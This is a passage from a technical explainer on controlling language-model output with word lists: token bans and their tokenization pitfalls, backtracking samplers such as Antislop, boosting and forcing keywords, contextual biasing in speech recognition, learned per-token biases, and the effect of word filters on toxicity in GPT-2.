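If the banned mass is tiny throughout, all of these methods give nearly the same output. For example, if b never exceeds 0.0001 in texts of up to 500 tokens, the product lies between 0.95 and 1 for every clean text, and so does Z. Stepwise banning therefore cannot change any text's share by more than about 5%. Banning a list of slurs in a model that answers cooking questions would probably fall in this range.

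Melcer and colleagues found something similar when they had StarCoder2 models write Python programs and banned function names that did not exist. For the 15-billion-parameter model, the ban changed at least one output in only about a fifth of the tasks. Over all tasks, 30.6% of its programs passed their tests without a ban, 30.8% with stepwise banning and 31.6% with Approximately Aligned Decoding.

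The distortion comes from variation in the banned mass between texts, so it also disappears if the banned mass is large but the same everywhere. With b = 0.01 at every step and a fixed length of 500 tokens, the product equals Z for every clean text and the ratio is exactly 1. Rejection sampling would need 152 attempts on average to produce a sample from the same distribution that stepwise banning samples from in one attempt.

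When text length can vary, the conditional distribution may be the worse choice. Short texts have fewer chances to include a banned word, so conditioning makes them relatively more likely. At b = 0.01 per step, conditioning multiplies the odds of a 50-token answer over a 500-token one by about 92. Stepwise banning leaves those odds unchanged, which is better for someone who wants a full answer.

Anyone who controls the sampling software can measure the distortion, because b is available at every step. Lipkin and colleagues recommend using the running product of (1 − b_t) as a warning sign of a poor text. If several drafts of the same answer have similar products, correcting the distortion would change little. A product a thousand times smaller than the others means the ban has forced that draft away from what the model was likely to write.

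## Why a banned word is not a banned token

People put words on a block list, but the software bans token IDs, and the two rarely match one to one. Because a word can have many different tokens, a ban can miss the intended word. It can also block words that nobody objects to, because one token can be part of many words.

### One word, many tokens

Many bans miss because of the leading space. In *[Reproducible] gpt-3.5-turbo logit_bias -100 not functioning*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user banned the token "model" and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to introduce itself. The reply still contained "AI language model", because the model writes " model", with the space, in the middle of a sentence, and the user had not banned that token. Another user there could not get rid of "sorry" in the model's refusals until they banned " sorry".

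A reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Exclude words from GPT-2 generate( )* repeats the library's advice to add a space before each word when looking up its IDs for `bad_words_ids`. This bans the word's usual form but not the form without a space, which can appear at the start of a text or after an opening quotation mark.

The IDs also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. According to *Feedback on OpenAI API Documentation*, another forum thread, the IDs in OpenAI's help article belong to GPT-3's tokenizer, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use 1712 for "time" and 892 for " time". The article's sample code sends those IDs from the article to GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the thread is right, the code bans two unrelated tokens and does not ban "time".

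Capitals and inflections add more forms. The verb "delve" has four inflected forms (delve, delves, delved, delving). Each can be lowercase, capitalized or all caps, with or without a space in front. That makes 24 strings for one verb, and any of them may be a single token or several.

### One token, many words

Rare words often share their tokens with other words. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which may split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" to prevent "catatonic" also bans every other word that starts with that token. The swear-word experiment by Ahmed and colleagues had the same problem. Their list, with a space-prefixed copy of each entry, contained 871 different tokens, some of which were bad only in combination with others.

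How much this matters depends on the length of the list and the kind of text. One contributor to *Feedback on OpenAI API Documentation* wanted words like "bolster" and "unveil" to appear less often in automatic summaries, so they penalised every token in those words. After a few weeks they saw a clear reduction and no harm to the rest of the wording. However, this is one person's impression of a short list in a narrow application, where a few missing tokens are easy to overlook.

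A model whose tokens were all whole words would avoid the splitting problem. *Most Language Models can be Poets too* (2023) gives the example of Transformer-XL, an older model with a vocabulary of 267,735 entries, more than five times the size of GPT-3's. Most developers use parts of words instead because a larger vocabulary needs much more memory and computation. Even with whole-word tokens, banning "delve" would not ban "delved", which would be a separate entry.

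### Three ways to ban a word of several tokens

The software can ban every token of the word at every step. It can also allow the first tokens and ban only the one that would complete the word. Or it can let the model finish the word, return to where the word began and sample again, which is called backtracking.

Suppose a model continues "On the bed lay a" with " cat" or " man", each with probability 0.5. After " cat", it ends the word there with probability 0.6 and adds "atonic" with probability 0.4. The banned list contains only "catatonic".

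| | "cat" | "catatonic" | "man" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Ban both tokens | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Ban only the completing token | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Backtrack | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Conditional distribution | 0.375 | 0 | 0.625 |

If "catatonic" is split into the tokens " cat" and "atonic", banning both tokens also removes the word "cat". Banning only "atonic" forces every text that has reached " cat" to be about a cat, and repeated bans distort whole texts in the same way. Backtracking makes the opposite error, because it rules out " cat" at that position once "catatonic" has appeared, but in this example it comes closest to the model's distribution conditioned on the banned word not appearing.

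The `bad_words` setting in vLLM blocks the token that would complete a listed word. Before generation starts, vLLM converts each word into a sequence of token IDs. At each step, it checks whether the most recent IDs match all but the last ID in that sequence. If they do, it sets the logit of the sequence's last token to minus infinity. If a listed word is a single token, vLLM blocks that token at every step.

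This comparison covers one way of splitting the word, and there are usually others. "Catatonic" has nine letters and eight places to cut it, which gives 2⁸ = 256 splits, minus any that need a token the vocabulary lacks. Models rarely produce unusual splits, but a ban makes them more likely. Suppose the model has written " cat" and gives "atonic" a probability of 0.98, "at" 0.01 and everything else 0.01. Banning "atonic" multiplies the other probabilities by 50, so "at" rises to 0.50. If "onic" comes next, the reader sees the banned word in full, but the software finds no match.

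vLLM can also miss the ordinary form of a word. It adds the space-prefixed version to the list only if that version has the same number of tokens as the plain one and a different first token. Imagine a tokenizer that splits "delve" into "del" and "ve" but has a single token for " delve". The lengths differ, so vLLM bans only the two-token form and leaves the one that appears in the middle of sentences. Typing a space before the word does not help, because the software strips it. The user would have to look up the ID of " delve" and give it a bias of −100.

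Short words cause the reverse problem. As *Most Language Models can be Poets too* notes, most models don't indicate whether a token is a full word or part of one. If "cat" is on the list, vLLM blocks the token "cat" even where it would have begun "catatonic". Software that backtracks can wait for the next token to see whether the word has ended.

### Inflected forms in Czech

Czech nouns have seven cases in the singular and plural, so a list of exact forms misses many forms of a noun. In *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023) tested several ways of banning words in English-to-Czech translation. In one test, a model translated 50 sentences. The researchers then banned the words in each translation, except very common ones, and had the model translate the sentences again, aiming for a good translation in different words.

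One experiment compared a penalty on every token of a listed word with a penalty on only the token that completes the word. The penalty was subtracted from the token's logit, so a penalty of 1 divided the token's odds by 2.7 and a penalty of 3 divided them by 20. The experiment scored translations with BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with human ones on a scale from 0 to 100. Each sentence had up to 1,000 human translations, so a good rewording could also score well.

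| Penalty | Every token: listed words still present | BLEU | Completing token: listed words still present | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 46.5 | 100% | 46.5 |
| 0.2 | 76% | 45.9 | 89% | 46.6 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 45.1 | 73% | 46.0 |
| 1 | 52% | 41.6 | 62% | 42.6 |
| 2 | 32% | 32.5 | 46% | 35.5 |
| 3 | 18% | 20.2 | 30% | 26.8 |

Jon and colleagues conclude that penalising only the completing token works better than penalising every token, but the advantage seems to hold only for light penalties. At the same penalty, penalising only the completing token gives a higher BLEU score but leaves more of the listed words in place, so it is fairer to compare settings that leave about the same share. When about 73% of the listed words remain, it scores roughly half a point higher. When about 30% remain, it scores 26.8, compared with 32.5 for penalising every token.

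A second test listed only words that were missing from the human translation. The completing-token penalty did better in this test even when it was strong, scoring 49.4 against 47.1 when about a third of the listed words remained. Fifty sentences are too few for the result to be conclusive.

The researchers also trained a model to avoid listed words by attaching a list to each English sentence in its training data. Unlike a mask, this method doesn't change the logits during generation. On a set of news articles from 2020, only 9% of the banned forms appeared in the model's translations. But when the researchers reduced all the words to their dictionary forms, 34% of the banned words appeared in some form. In a sentence about the rapper Mac Miller, four of the eight listed words appeared in another inflection, such as "text" for "texty" (lyrics). The word for "discussion" appeared with a different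 spelling, "diskuzi" for "diskusi".

The model still produced one listed word, using different tokens from those on the list. The list had it as "útvar" and "ového", but after an opening quotation mark the model wrote it as "ú", "t", "var" and "ového". Comparing token IDs, as vLLM does, would also have missed this. Banning each listed token separately would have caught it, since "ového" occurs in both splits.

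A mask would stop most of the exact forms that got through, but it would leave every unlisted inflection available and raise its probability when it rescales the remaining tokens. The 34% is therefore not an estimate for masking. Inflection should be a smaller problem in English, which has far fewer forms per word.

Jon and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training another model with stems on the list instead of full forms. The share present in exact form rose from 9% to 22%, and the share present in any form rose from 34% to 39%. They describe this as partly successful because the gap between the two measures narrowed from 25 to 17 points, but it narrowed only because more of the exact forms appeared.

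A mask can cover related forms by banning every token that shares a stem or a string of letters with the listed word, as researchers have done with "wait" in reasoning models. Such a ban can easily become too broad. *Don't Say It!* (2026), a study of models playing the word game Taboo, used a stem ban that sometimes blocked suitable words because they shared a root with a forbidden one.

### Backtracking and soft bans

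Paech and colleagues, who built the Antislop sampler, ran the most detailed test of backtracking. They use "slop" to mean words and phrases that language models overuse. For example, Gemma-3-12b, an open-weight model from Google, used the name "Elara" in its stories about 85,000 times as often as people do in their writing.

The sampler keeps a record of every token and of the distribution from which it came. After each new token, it searches the text for listed patterns. When it finds one, it goes back to the pattern's first token and lowers that token's probability according to the formula

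p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

where s is a strength between 0 and 1. It then draws again from the altered distribution. If the same token comes up a second time, the sampler keeps it and ignores that occurrence from then on, since it could otherwise loop forever.

The formula amounts to a logit bias of about −23s at a single position. At s = 1, it divides the probability by ten billion, which is close to a total ban. Lower values of s give a soft ban, which makes a listed word unlikely but still possible when the alternatives are much worse.

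The soft ban also relies on a filter called min-p, which removes every token whose probability is below a given fraction of the most likely token's. Paech and colleagues give the example of an essay on tapestry weaving, written with "tapestry" on the list. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", 0.0005. With s = 0.2, the ban lowers the probability of "Tapestry" to 0.99 × 10⁻² = 0.0099. "Mural" is now about 5% as likely as "Tapestry", which is still below the min-p threshold of 10%, so the filter removes "Mural" and the model writes "Tapestry".

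The outcome depends heavily on s. "Mural" passes the filter once s reaches about 0.23. Counting only these two tokens, it would be chosen in the second draw about one time in three at s = 0.3 and five times in six at s = 0.4. The question about Prince Myshkin, where " Idiot" had probability 0.99 and " Brothers" 0.006, needs an even weaker ban. At s = 0.2, " Brothers" and " Gambler" both pass the filter, and the right answer appears only about 55% of the time. At s = 0.1, only " Idiot" passes.

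Paech and colleagues tested the soft ban by asking for a 500-word story that used a listed phrase exactly three times. They recommend s = 0.4, which allowed the phrases on request and removed about 90% of listed patterns from ordinary stories. Real requests like this probably make the phrase more likely than "Tapestry" was in their invented example.

The sampler searches the text instead of comparing token IDs, so it finds a word however the model has split it. It ignores capitalization and matches a string only when no letter comes directly before or after it, so a ban on "cat" does not affect "cation". Inflections therefore need their own entries. In the researchers' count of overused words across 67 models, "flickered", "flicker" and "flickering" are listed separately and take the top three places.

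The sampler also accepts regular expressions, which describe a pattern of characters instead of one fixed string. With these, it removed every "not x, but y" construction that the researchers' patterns could detect in a small Qwen model's output.

### How backtracking compared with token bans

The main experiment used gemma-3-12b, lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 overused patterns, and 1,000 story prompts from Reddit. GPT-5 judged each story on spelling, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality. Without a ban, the stories scored 67.8 out of 100.

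Paech and colleagues call token banning with a bias of −100 unusable at 2,000 patterns. At 8,000 patterns, its score fell to 28, with heavy repetition, misspellings and incoherent text. The Antislop sampler removed all the listed patterns at every list size and scored slightly above the unaltered model.

The token ban in this comparison was unusually harsh. According to the published settings, the list of 2,000 consisted of 1,000 words, 500 two-word phrases and 500 three-word phrases. The researchers describe token banning as acting on the first token of a banned sequence. If so, banning a phrase like "voice barely above a whisper" means banning "voice" everywhere. The score of 28 is therefore a poor guide to how a ban on 200 carefully chosen words would perform. The experiment also didn't test the obvious middle option of banning only the token that completes a banned phrase.

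The sampler's complete suppression is also unsurprising, since a program that searches for listed strings and rewrites each one at full strength should remove all of them. What the model writes instead matters more, and the researchers' software runs a second round to catch overused patterns that emerge after the first list takes effect.

The quality scores need some caution too, because Paech and colleagues are assessing their own tool with a language model as the judge. They recommend that others repeat the ratings with human readers. They leave the suppression of toxic text to future work, so the experiment doesn't show how well the sampler would handle a list of slurs.

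Backtracking is slow because the software throws away text and generates it again, sometimes hundreds of times in one answer. The sampler produced 69% fewer tokens per second with a list of 1,000 patterns and 96% fewer with 8,000. An answer that normally takes 10 seconds would take about 32 seconds with the shorter list and over four minutes with the longer one. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures. Most lists are much shorter, and this version of the sampler wasted time by generating text in chunks and checking each chunk only after finishing it.

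### Training the model to avoid the list

To avoid the delay, Paech and colleagues also offer Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), which trains the model itself instead of applying a word list to the distribution. The training data comes from the sampler. Each time it backtracks, it records the text so far, the token it rejected and some plausible alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

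If Δ is the logit of an alternative minus the logit of the rejected token, training tries to reduce

ln(1 + e^(m − Δ))

where m is the desired lead. The weight on this term shrinks as the lead grows and reaches zero when Δ equals m, so training stops pushing once the alternative is far enough ahead. Two further terms penalise changes to the logits, lightly for the tokens in the example and more strictly for the rest of the vocabulary. When the researchers effectively removed the limit on the lead, the quality score fell to 19.6 and the model began repeating single words.

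They compared FTPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for training a model to prefer one answer over another, using the same examples:

| List | FTPO: patterns removed | Quality | DPO: patterns removed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 82% | 63.0 |
| 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 81% | 58.2 |
| 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 81% | 54.6 |

FTPO removed fewer patterns than the sampler, but the trained model needs no backtracking. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 59.0% to 55.9% with the shortest list and was unchanged with the longest. The method worked less well on Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta that tended to become repetitive during training. The researchers had to restrict training to the model's final layer, and the method then removed only 66% of the patterns on a list of 1,000.

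## Boosting: raising the probability of listed words

A word list can also make words more likely. The software adds a positive number δ to the logit of every listed token at every step. If the listed tokens had a total probability g at some step, their new total is

g′ = g·e^δ / (1 − g + g·e^δ)

Adding δ to a token's logit multiplies its exponential in the softmax by e^δ. If the listed tokens had total probability g before the boost, their weight becomes g·e^δ, while the weight of the other tokens stays at 1 − g. The softmax then divides both weights by their sum, so the boost multiplies the odds, g / (1 − g), by e^δ. A negative δ gives a soft ban by the same formula.

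Suppose a microwave recipe site boosts " microwave". Without the boost, the model gives the word a probability of 0.15 after "Heat it in the" and 0.0001 after "Stir in the" (both probabilities are invented).

| Boost δ | Odds multiplied by | After "Heat it in the" | After "Stir in the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.57 | 0.0007 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.96 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.9997 | 0.69 |

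A boost of 2 makes the word common where it was already plausible and has almost no effect where it was rare. A boost of 10 can bring in a rare word, but it leaves almost no chance of any other continuation where the word was already plausible. It also produces errors such as "Stir in the microwave".

A listed word reaches a 50% probability when δ equals ln((1 − g) / g), which is 1.7 in the first case and 9.2 in the second. Whatever the starting probability, raising δ by 4.4 takes the word from 10% to 90%, so the range between "rarely" and "nearly always" is narrow. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that a bias of 1 was too weak for "microwave" and 10 was too strong.

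Like a ban, a boost preserves the ratios among the unlisted tokens. It also preserves the ratios among the listed ones, so it is the smallest change, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, that gives the list a total probability of g′. But boosting a long list mostly helps the listed words that were already most likely. If one listed name is 100 times as likely as another before the boost, it is still 100 times as likely afterwards.

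### Side effects over a whole text

People who boost a word often want it to appear just once, but the software applies the boost at every step. Suppose " microwave" has a probability of 0.0001 at each of 300 steps. Without a boost, it has a 3% chance of appearing. With δ = 4, the chance is 80% and the word appears 1.6 times on average. With δ = 5, the chance is 99% and the average is 4.4. A boost large enough to give the word a 95% chance of appearing at least once makes it appear three times on average. Switching off the boost after the word first appears avoids this repetition.

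A boost also takes probability away from everything that isn't on the list, including punctuation. In *Weighted Decoding for Vocabulary Acquisition*, a student project, Walker, Bourget and Nguyen (2024) had Llama 3.1 8B write example sentences for language learners while boosting the 500 most common English words. A boost of 4 gave the best balance between simple vocabulary and quality. Higher boosts tended to produce long, run-on sentences, probably because the list contained no punctuation.

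The formula shows how this could happen. If listed words have a total probability of 0.6 at some point and a full stop has 0.3, a boost of 4 cuts the full stop's probability to 0.009. Walker and colleagues suggest adding punctuation to the list. They also found that with stronger boosts, the model more often omitted the word it was supposed to illustrate, although that word was on the list too. The project used only 20 target words, so the best value of 4 is a rough guide at most.

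Boosting some tokens can also make the token that ends a text less likely. In *Logit Bias default bias and blocking tokens not in list*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user wanted to allow only certain tokens. A respondent suggested strongly promoting those tokens, but warned that this would also prevent the model from ending its output.

### Word lists for poems and chatbots

In *Hafez* (2017), Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues describe a program that writes four-line poems on a topic chosen by the user. It first picks rhyming words related to the topic. A neural network then fills in the lines, restricted to word sequences that fit the metre and rhymes. For each candidate word w, the program computes

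score(w) = score so far + ln p(w) + Σ wᵢ fᵢ(w)

where each fᵢ measures some feature of the word and wᵢ is the weight on that feature. For a word list, f is 1 if the word is on the list and 0 otherwise, so the weight is simply δ. Users could enter words they wanted, which got a weight of 5, and words they wanted to ban, which got −5. The second is a soft ban that divides a word's odds by 148. The program also had lists of topical words and curse words, and sliders for features such as sentiment and word length.

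In 71% of 62 test sessions, users rated at least one poem with adjusted sliders above the default poem. Each user had to make at least five adjusted poems, so one could easily beat the default by luck, which weakens this evidence. When 18 other people compared the default poems with the reported best ones, they agreed with the original ranking 72% of the time. These results concern all the sliders together, so they don't isolate the effect of boosting a list.

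*What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) applied the same formula to a small chatbot under the name weighted decoding. One feature was a list of nine question words and the question mark. Boosting the list produced more questions, but also replies such as "What???????" and "Who? When? How?". A negative weight discouraged harmless statements such as "I'm learning how to knit", because it contains "how". The aim was to make the chatbot ask questions, and a list of question words is only a rough substitute for that.

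Another feature measured how rare a word is, on a scale from 0 to 1. When a user mentioned studying law, the unaltered chatbot replied "That sounds like a lot of fun!" With a weight of 3 on this feature, it added a question about how long the user had been studying. At 7 it wrote "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and at 10 it produced fragments of several languages. Replies became nonsense at different weights in different examples, so no single weight was safe for all of them.

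A moderate weight still helped. See and colleagues had over 100 people chat with each version. Among the versions that weighted rare words, a weight of 4 gave the most engaging chatbot, though its replies were somewhat less fluent and made somewhat less sense. For questions, they preferred to train the model with a control setting. This required retraining, but changing the setting varied the share of replies containing a question from 1.4% to 97.7% without producing the strings of question marks.

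### Forcing a word to appear

No finite boost guarantees that a word will appear. Forcing a word means ensuring that the finished text contains it at least once. A bias of 100 in OpenAI's interface isn't a useful way to do this, because it makes the model select the same token at every step.

Pascual, Egressy and colleagues (2021), in *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation*, move from boosting keywords to forcing them by changing δ as the text grows. Their method, Keyword2Text, starts with a moderate boost and increases it exponentially until a keyword appears, then removes that word from the list and starts again with a weaker boost. If the remaining space is only just enough for the missing keywords, the method forces them in by making δ infinite. Until then, it also discards any end-of-text token.

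The method also boosts words related to the keyword. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. Each token's boost is δ times the cosine of the angle between its vector and the keyword's, or zero if the cosine is negative. This can lead the text towards a subject where the keyword fits.

Pascual and colleagues tested the boost without forcing by having GPT-2 write 90-token texts with five unrelated keywords. They measured repetition as the share of four-token sequences that repeat earlier ones.

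| Boost | Exact words only: keywords present | Perplexity | Repetition | With related words: keywords present | Perplexity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 34.6 | 2.4% | 0.6% | 34.6 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 34.5 | 3.7% | 12.2% | 29.8 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 52.0% | 46.7 | 7.2% | 72.6% | 44.8 | 8.7% |
| 20 | 84.4% | 225.9 | 33.0% | 95.1% | 99.3 | 13.4% |

The exact-word columns show the same difficulty as the microwave example. A boost of 5 rarely works, while a boost of 20 brings in most of the keywords but badly degrades the text. Top-p, set to 0.9 here, probably makes weak boosts even less effective, since it removes words that are still in the unlikely tail after the boost. Boosting related words as well brings in more keywords at every strength, and at 20 it causes far less repetition.

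Every keyword appeared when forcing was on, and an initial boost of 5 gave the best text. The researchers also had GPT-2 continue ten news articles with and without forced keywords, and readers found the two versions about equally fluent and natural. GPT-2 wrote worse news articles than current models do, so an awkwardly placed keyword may have stood out less in its writing.

### Names in speech recognition

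Speech recognition software often has to transcribe names that were rare or absent in its training data, such as those in a user's contacts. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) traces the use of boosted phrase lists in a working product back to 2015. Google lets customers of its speech service set the strength of the boost, and warns of false positives in the documentation.

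Most names consist of several tokens. *A Neural Model for Contextual Biasing Score Learning and Filtering* (2025) describes a common procedure that adds a bonus for each token that continues a listed phrase and cancels the accumulated bonus if the match breaks. For example, if "Catalina" is on the list and splits into "Cat" and "alina", a transcript gets a bonus at "Cat" and loses it if the next token is "s". This works because the speech recogniser keeps several candidate transcripts and can still choose another one. A program that samples one token at a time can't undo the boost's influence after choosing "Cat" unless it backtracks.

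Boosting is easier in speech recognition than in free writing because the audio helps rule out wrong words. When nothing in the audio sounds like a listed name, the name's probability is presumably so small that the boost makes no difference. But boosting can insert a listed name when the speaker says a similar-sounding word. If someone says "the cat is outside" and the recogniser gives the listed name "Kat" a probability of 0.02, a boost of 5 raises it to 0.75. Researchers call this error over-biasing.

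Unneeded names on the list add to the risk. *Enhancing the Robustness of Contextual ASR to Varying Biasing Information Volumes* (2025) tests for over-biasing with a list of 414 names, few of which occur in the recordings. The *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) extracts keywords from the papers that accompany recorded talks. Boosting only the keywords from each talk's own paper gave fewer word errors overall than boosting one combined list for all the talks. Long lists can still be practical, since *TurboBias* (2025) reports better accuracy and speed than other open tools on lists of up to 20,000 phrases.

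The boost can also depend on what comes next. In *Peeking Into The Future For Contextual Biasing*, Selvakumar, Tseng and colleagues (2025) have the recogniser predict several tokens ahead and use those predictions to score each listed name as a whole. This reduced the error rate on names by up to 50% compared with the same kind of recogniser without the list. That figure is a best case for a trained method, so a fixed δ would probably reduce errors less.

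### Learning one bias for every token

The lists so far came from people who chose the words and tuned δ by hand. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, instead learn a separate bias for each token in the vocabulary. They add the same list of numbers to the logits at every step and leave the model unchanged. (Vocabulary shifting, a method for reducing toxic language, also relies on learned scores for individual tokens.)

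Suppose we want a model to answer more maths problems correctly. We would get the ideal distribution by keeping only the unaltered model's correct answers. As with clean texts, the exact probability of the next token w is proportional to p(w) × c(w), where c(w) is now the chance that the unaltered model reaches the correct answer after writing w. The ideal bias for w at that point is ln c(w).

This bias usually changes with the context, so a fixed list can't reproduce it. A fixed list is exactly right only if, for every token and context,

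ln c(w, context) = δ(w) + k(context)

where k can vary between contexts but is the same for all tokens in one context. In other words, some contexts may be more promising than others, but the relative advantage of one token over another must always be the same. If " So" leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and " Question" 40% in an easy problem, the figures might be 20% and 10% in a hard one. " So" is twice as good in both, and a bias of ln 2 = 0.69 in its favour is ideal everywhere. The digits "7" and "8" can't meet the condition, because "7" is right in one problem and "8" in another.

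To learn the biases, Cohen and colleagues let the model answer each training problem many times, grade the answers and pick random positions in each one. They estimate the average of c(w) as

Ẑ(w) = (1/M) Σ 1[the token there is w] × e^(r/τ) / p(w)

where M is the number of positions, p(w) is the token's probability at that position, r is the answer's reward and τ controls how strongly rewards count. For right-or-wrong grading, e^(r/τ) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

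The division by p(w) corrects for how often the model writes each token. A token with probability p comes up a fraction p of the time and earns 1/p when the answer is correct, so its average credit is p × c × 1/p = c. The estimate is therefore right on average, but it is erratic for rare tokens. One appearance at a probability of 0.001 earns a credit of 1,000, while most rare tokens never come up at all. To dampen this, the researchers add a small constant α before taking the logarithm. They then subtract the average over the vocabulary:

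δ(w) = ln(α + Ẑ(w)) − average

The result is close to an ordinary boosted list. The lowest value in the bias list trained for accuracy was only −0.00025. Since the values average zero, at most about 320 of the 128,256 tokens can have a bias of 0.1 or higher. Almost all the others have a bias near zero and lose probability mainly because the softmax rescales them.

That matters for hosted models because OpenAI limits requests to 1,024 biases, according to an error message quoted in the forum thread on blocking tokens. A shortened version of the accuracy list would probably fit, but Cohen and colleagues tested only the full list and a version with one shared bias for each of 32 groups of tokens, both on models they hosted themselves. Learning the biases also requires the probabilities of the tokens in each answer, which many reasoning models don't return. In *Logits are All We Need to Adapt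 Closed Models*, Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that providers could make closed models much more adaptable by giving access to logits.

Cohen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the improvement in average reward:

improvement ≥ (V₀ / R) × (1 − e^(−R/τ)) − R × ε × √(T/8)

Rewards range from 0 to R, V₀ is the average variance of the reward among answers to the same problem, T is the length in tokens, and ε measures how far the biases depart from the condition above. The first term is the guaranteed gain from an ideal context-dependent correction, and the second is the most that using a fixed list can subtract from that gain. If the model gets each problem right half of the time, the first term is at most 0.25. With answers of 1,024 tokens, the bound is then positive only if ε is below 0.022. ε is very unlikely to be that small for real text, because it combines the errors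 for the whole vocabulary. The accuracy experiments also used a reward of minus infinity for wrong answers, which the bound doesn't cover. For these two reasons, the method has to be judged by its test results.

The accuracy tests used Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics (MATH), school word problems (GSM8K) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Test | Questions | Unaltered model | With learned biases |
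|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 30.3% | 33.1% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 33.9% | 34.8% |
| GPQA | 45 | 22.2% | 28.9% |

Only the gain on MATH, about 140 more correct answers, is convincing. The GSM8K gain is well within the margin of error, and the GPQA gain is three questions. Guessing among GPQA's four options would give about 25%, so neither GPQA score is clearly better than chance. A standard form of fine-tuning with about ten million trained parameters got 31.1% on GPQA, one more correct answer than the learned biases.

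In a second experiment, the researchers gave shorter answers a higher reward and chose settings that kept accuracy close to the original. The table gives the average length, in tokens, of answers to MATH problems.

| Model | Unaltered | Learned biases | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 316 | 299 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 941 | 864 | 466 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,018 | 1,018 | 276 |

The biases shortened answers by 5% for Gemma and 8% for Llama. The experiment capped answers at 1,024 tokens, and most of Qwen's answers must have reached the cap, so a moderate reduction in their natural length wouldn't show up in the average.

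In the accuracy experiment, 137 of the tokens that Llama wrote became more likely and 5,602 became less likely. The tokens that gained most included the end-of-text token and " Problem", which the software also treated as a signal to stop. The digits 1, 2 and 3 also gained, as did words such as " Answer" and " Compute". Those that became less likely included " Question", " Lesson", " Moreover" and first names such as " Alice". Cohen and colleagues interpret this as steering the model away from starting a new exercise or copying the surroundings of a maths web page. The biases can help the model stick to the current problem and stop in time, but they can't supply the right calculation, which may be why the effects were small.

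The biases for shorter answers favoured a single line break over a blank line, and "Use" over "Using". They also made " Check" less likely, which saves tokens but may remove a useful check of the result. The token with the largest gain was "Personal", probably a leftover from web pages in the model's training data. Cohen and colleagues take it as a warning that the method also picks up accidental patterns.

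## How much toxic language a list of banned words removes

The first large test of banning swear words and slurs found only a small effect. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) banned a public list of these words in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. With the ban, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a toxic prompt would be toxic fell from 88% to 81%.

### The test on GPT-2

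The researchers took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 25,000 from each of four toxicity bands, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts were toxic and 77,000 were not. GPT-2 generated 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, with top-p set to 0.9.

Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scored every continuation from 0 to 1 for toxicity. It defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The researchers counted a continuation as toxic if it scored at least 0.5.

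Their word filter blocked only the token that would complete a listed word, as the `bad_words` setting in vLLM does. They compared it with several other methods, including vocabulary shifting, which adds a learned bias to every token in the vocabulary:

new logit of w = old logit of w + β × s(w)

Here s(w) measures how strongly the token w is associated with non-toxic text, and the strength β was 3. The researchers left GPT-2 unchanged, gave it documents labeled toxic or non-toxic, and adjusted each token's scores so that the model, with the scores added, predicted the documents better. The resulting boosted list covers the whole vocabulary and applies in every context, as in the later method of Cohen and colleagues.

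Two other methods trained GPT-2 further. One used about 150,000 documents from the least toxic 2% of a web collection. The other used a random selection of documents, each with a toxicity label, and then put the non-toxic label before every prompt. Finally, PPLM attaches a toxicity classifier to the model's internal state. Before the software draws each token, PPLM calculates and applies small changes to that state that would lower the classifier's toxicity estimate.

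The table gives the chance of at least one toxic continuation.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered GPT-2 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Word filter | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Further training with labels | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Further training on clean text | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| PPLM (10 continuations) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

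On the two sets of prompts, the word filter reduced toxicity about as much as vocabulary shifting and slightly more than training with labels. Further training on clean text reduced it far more.

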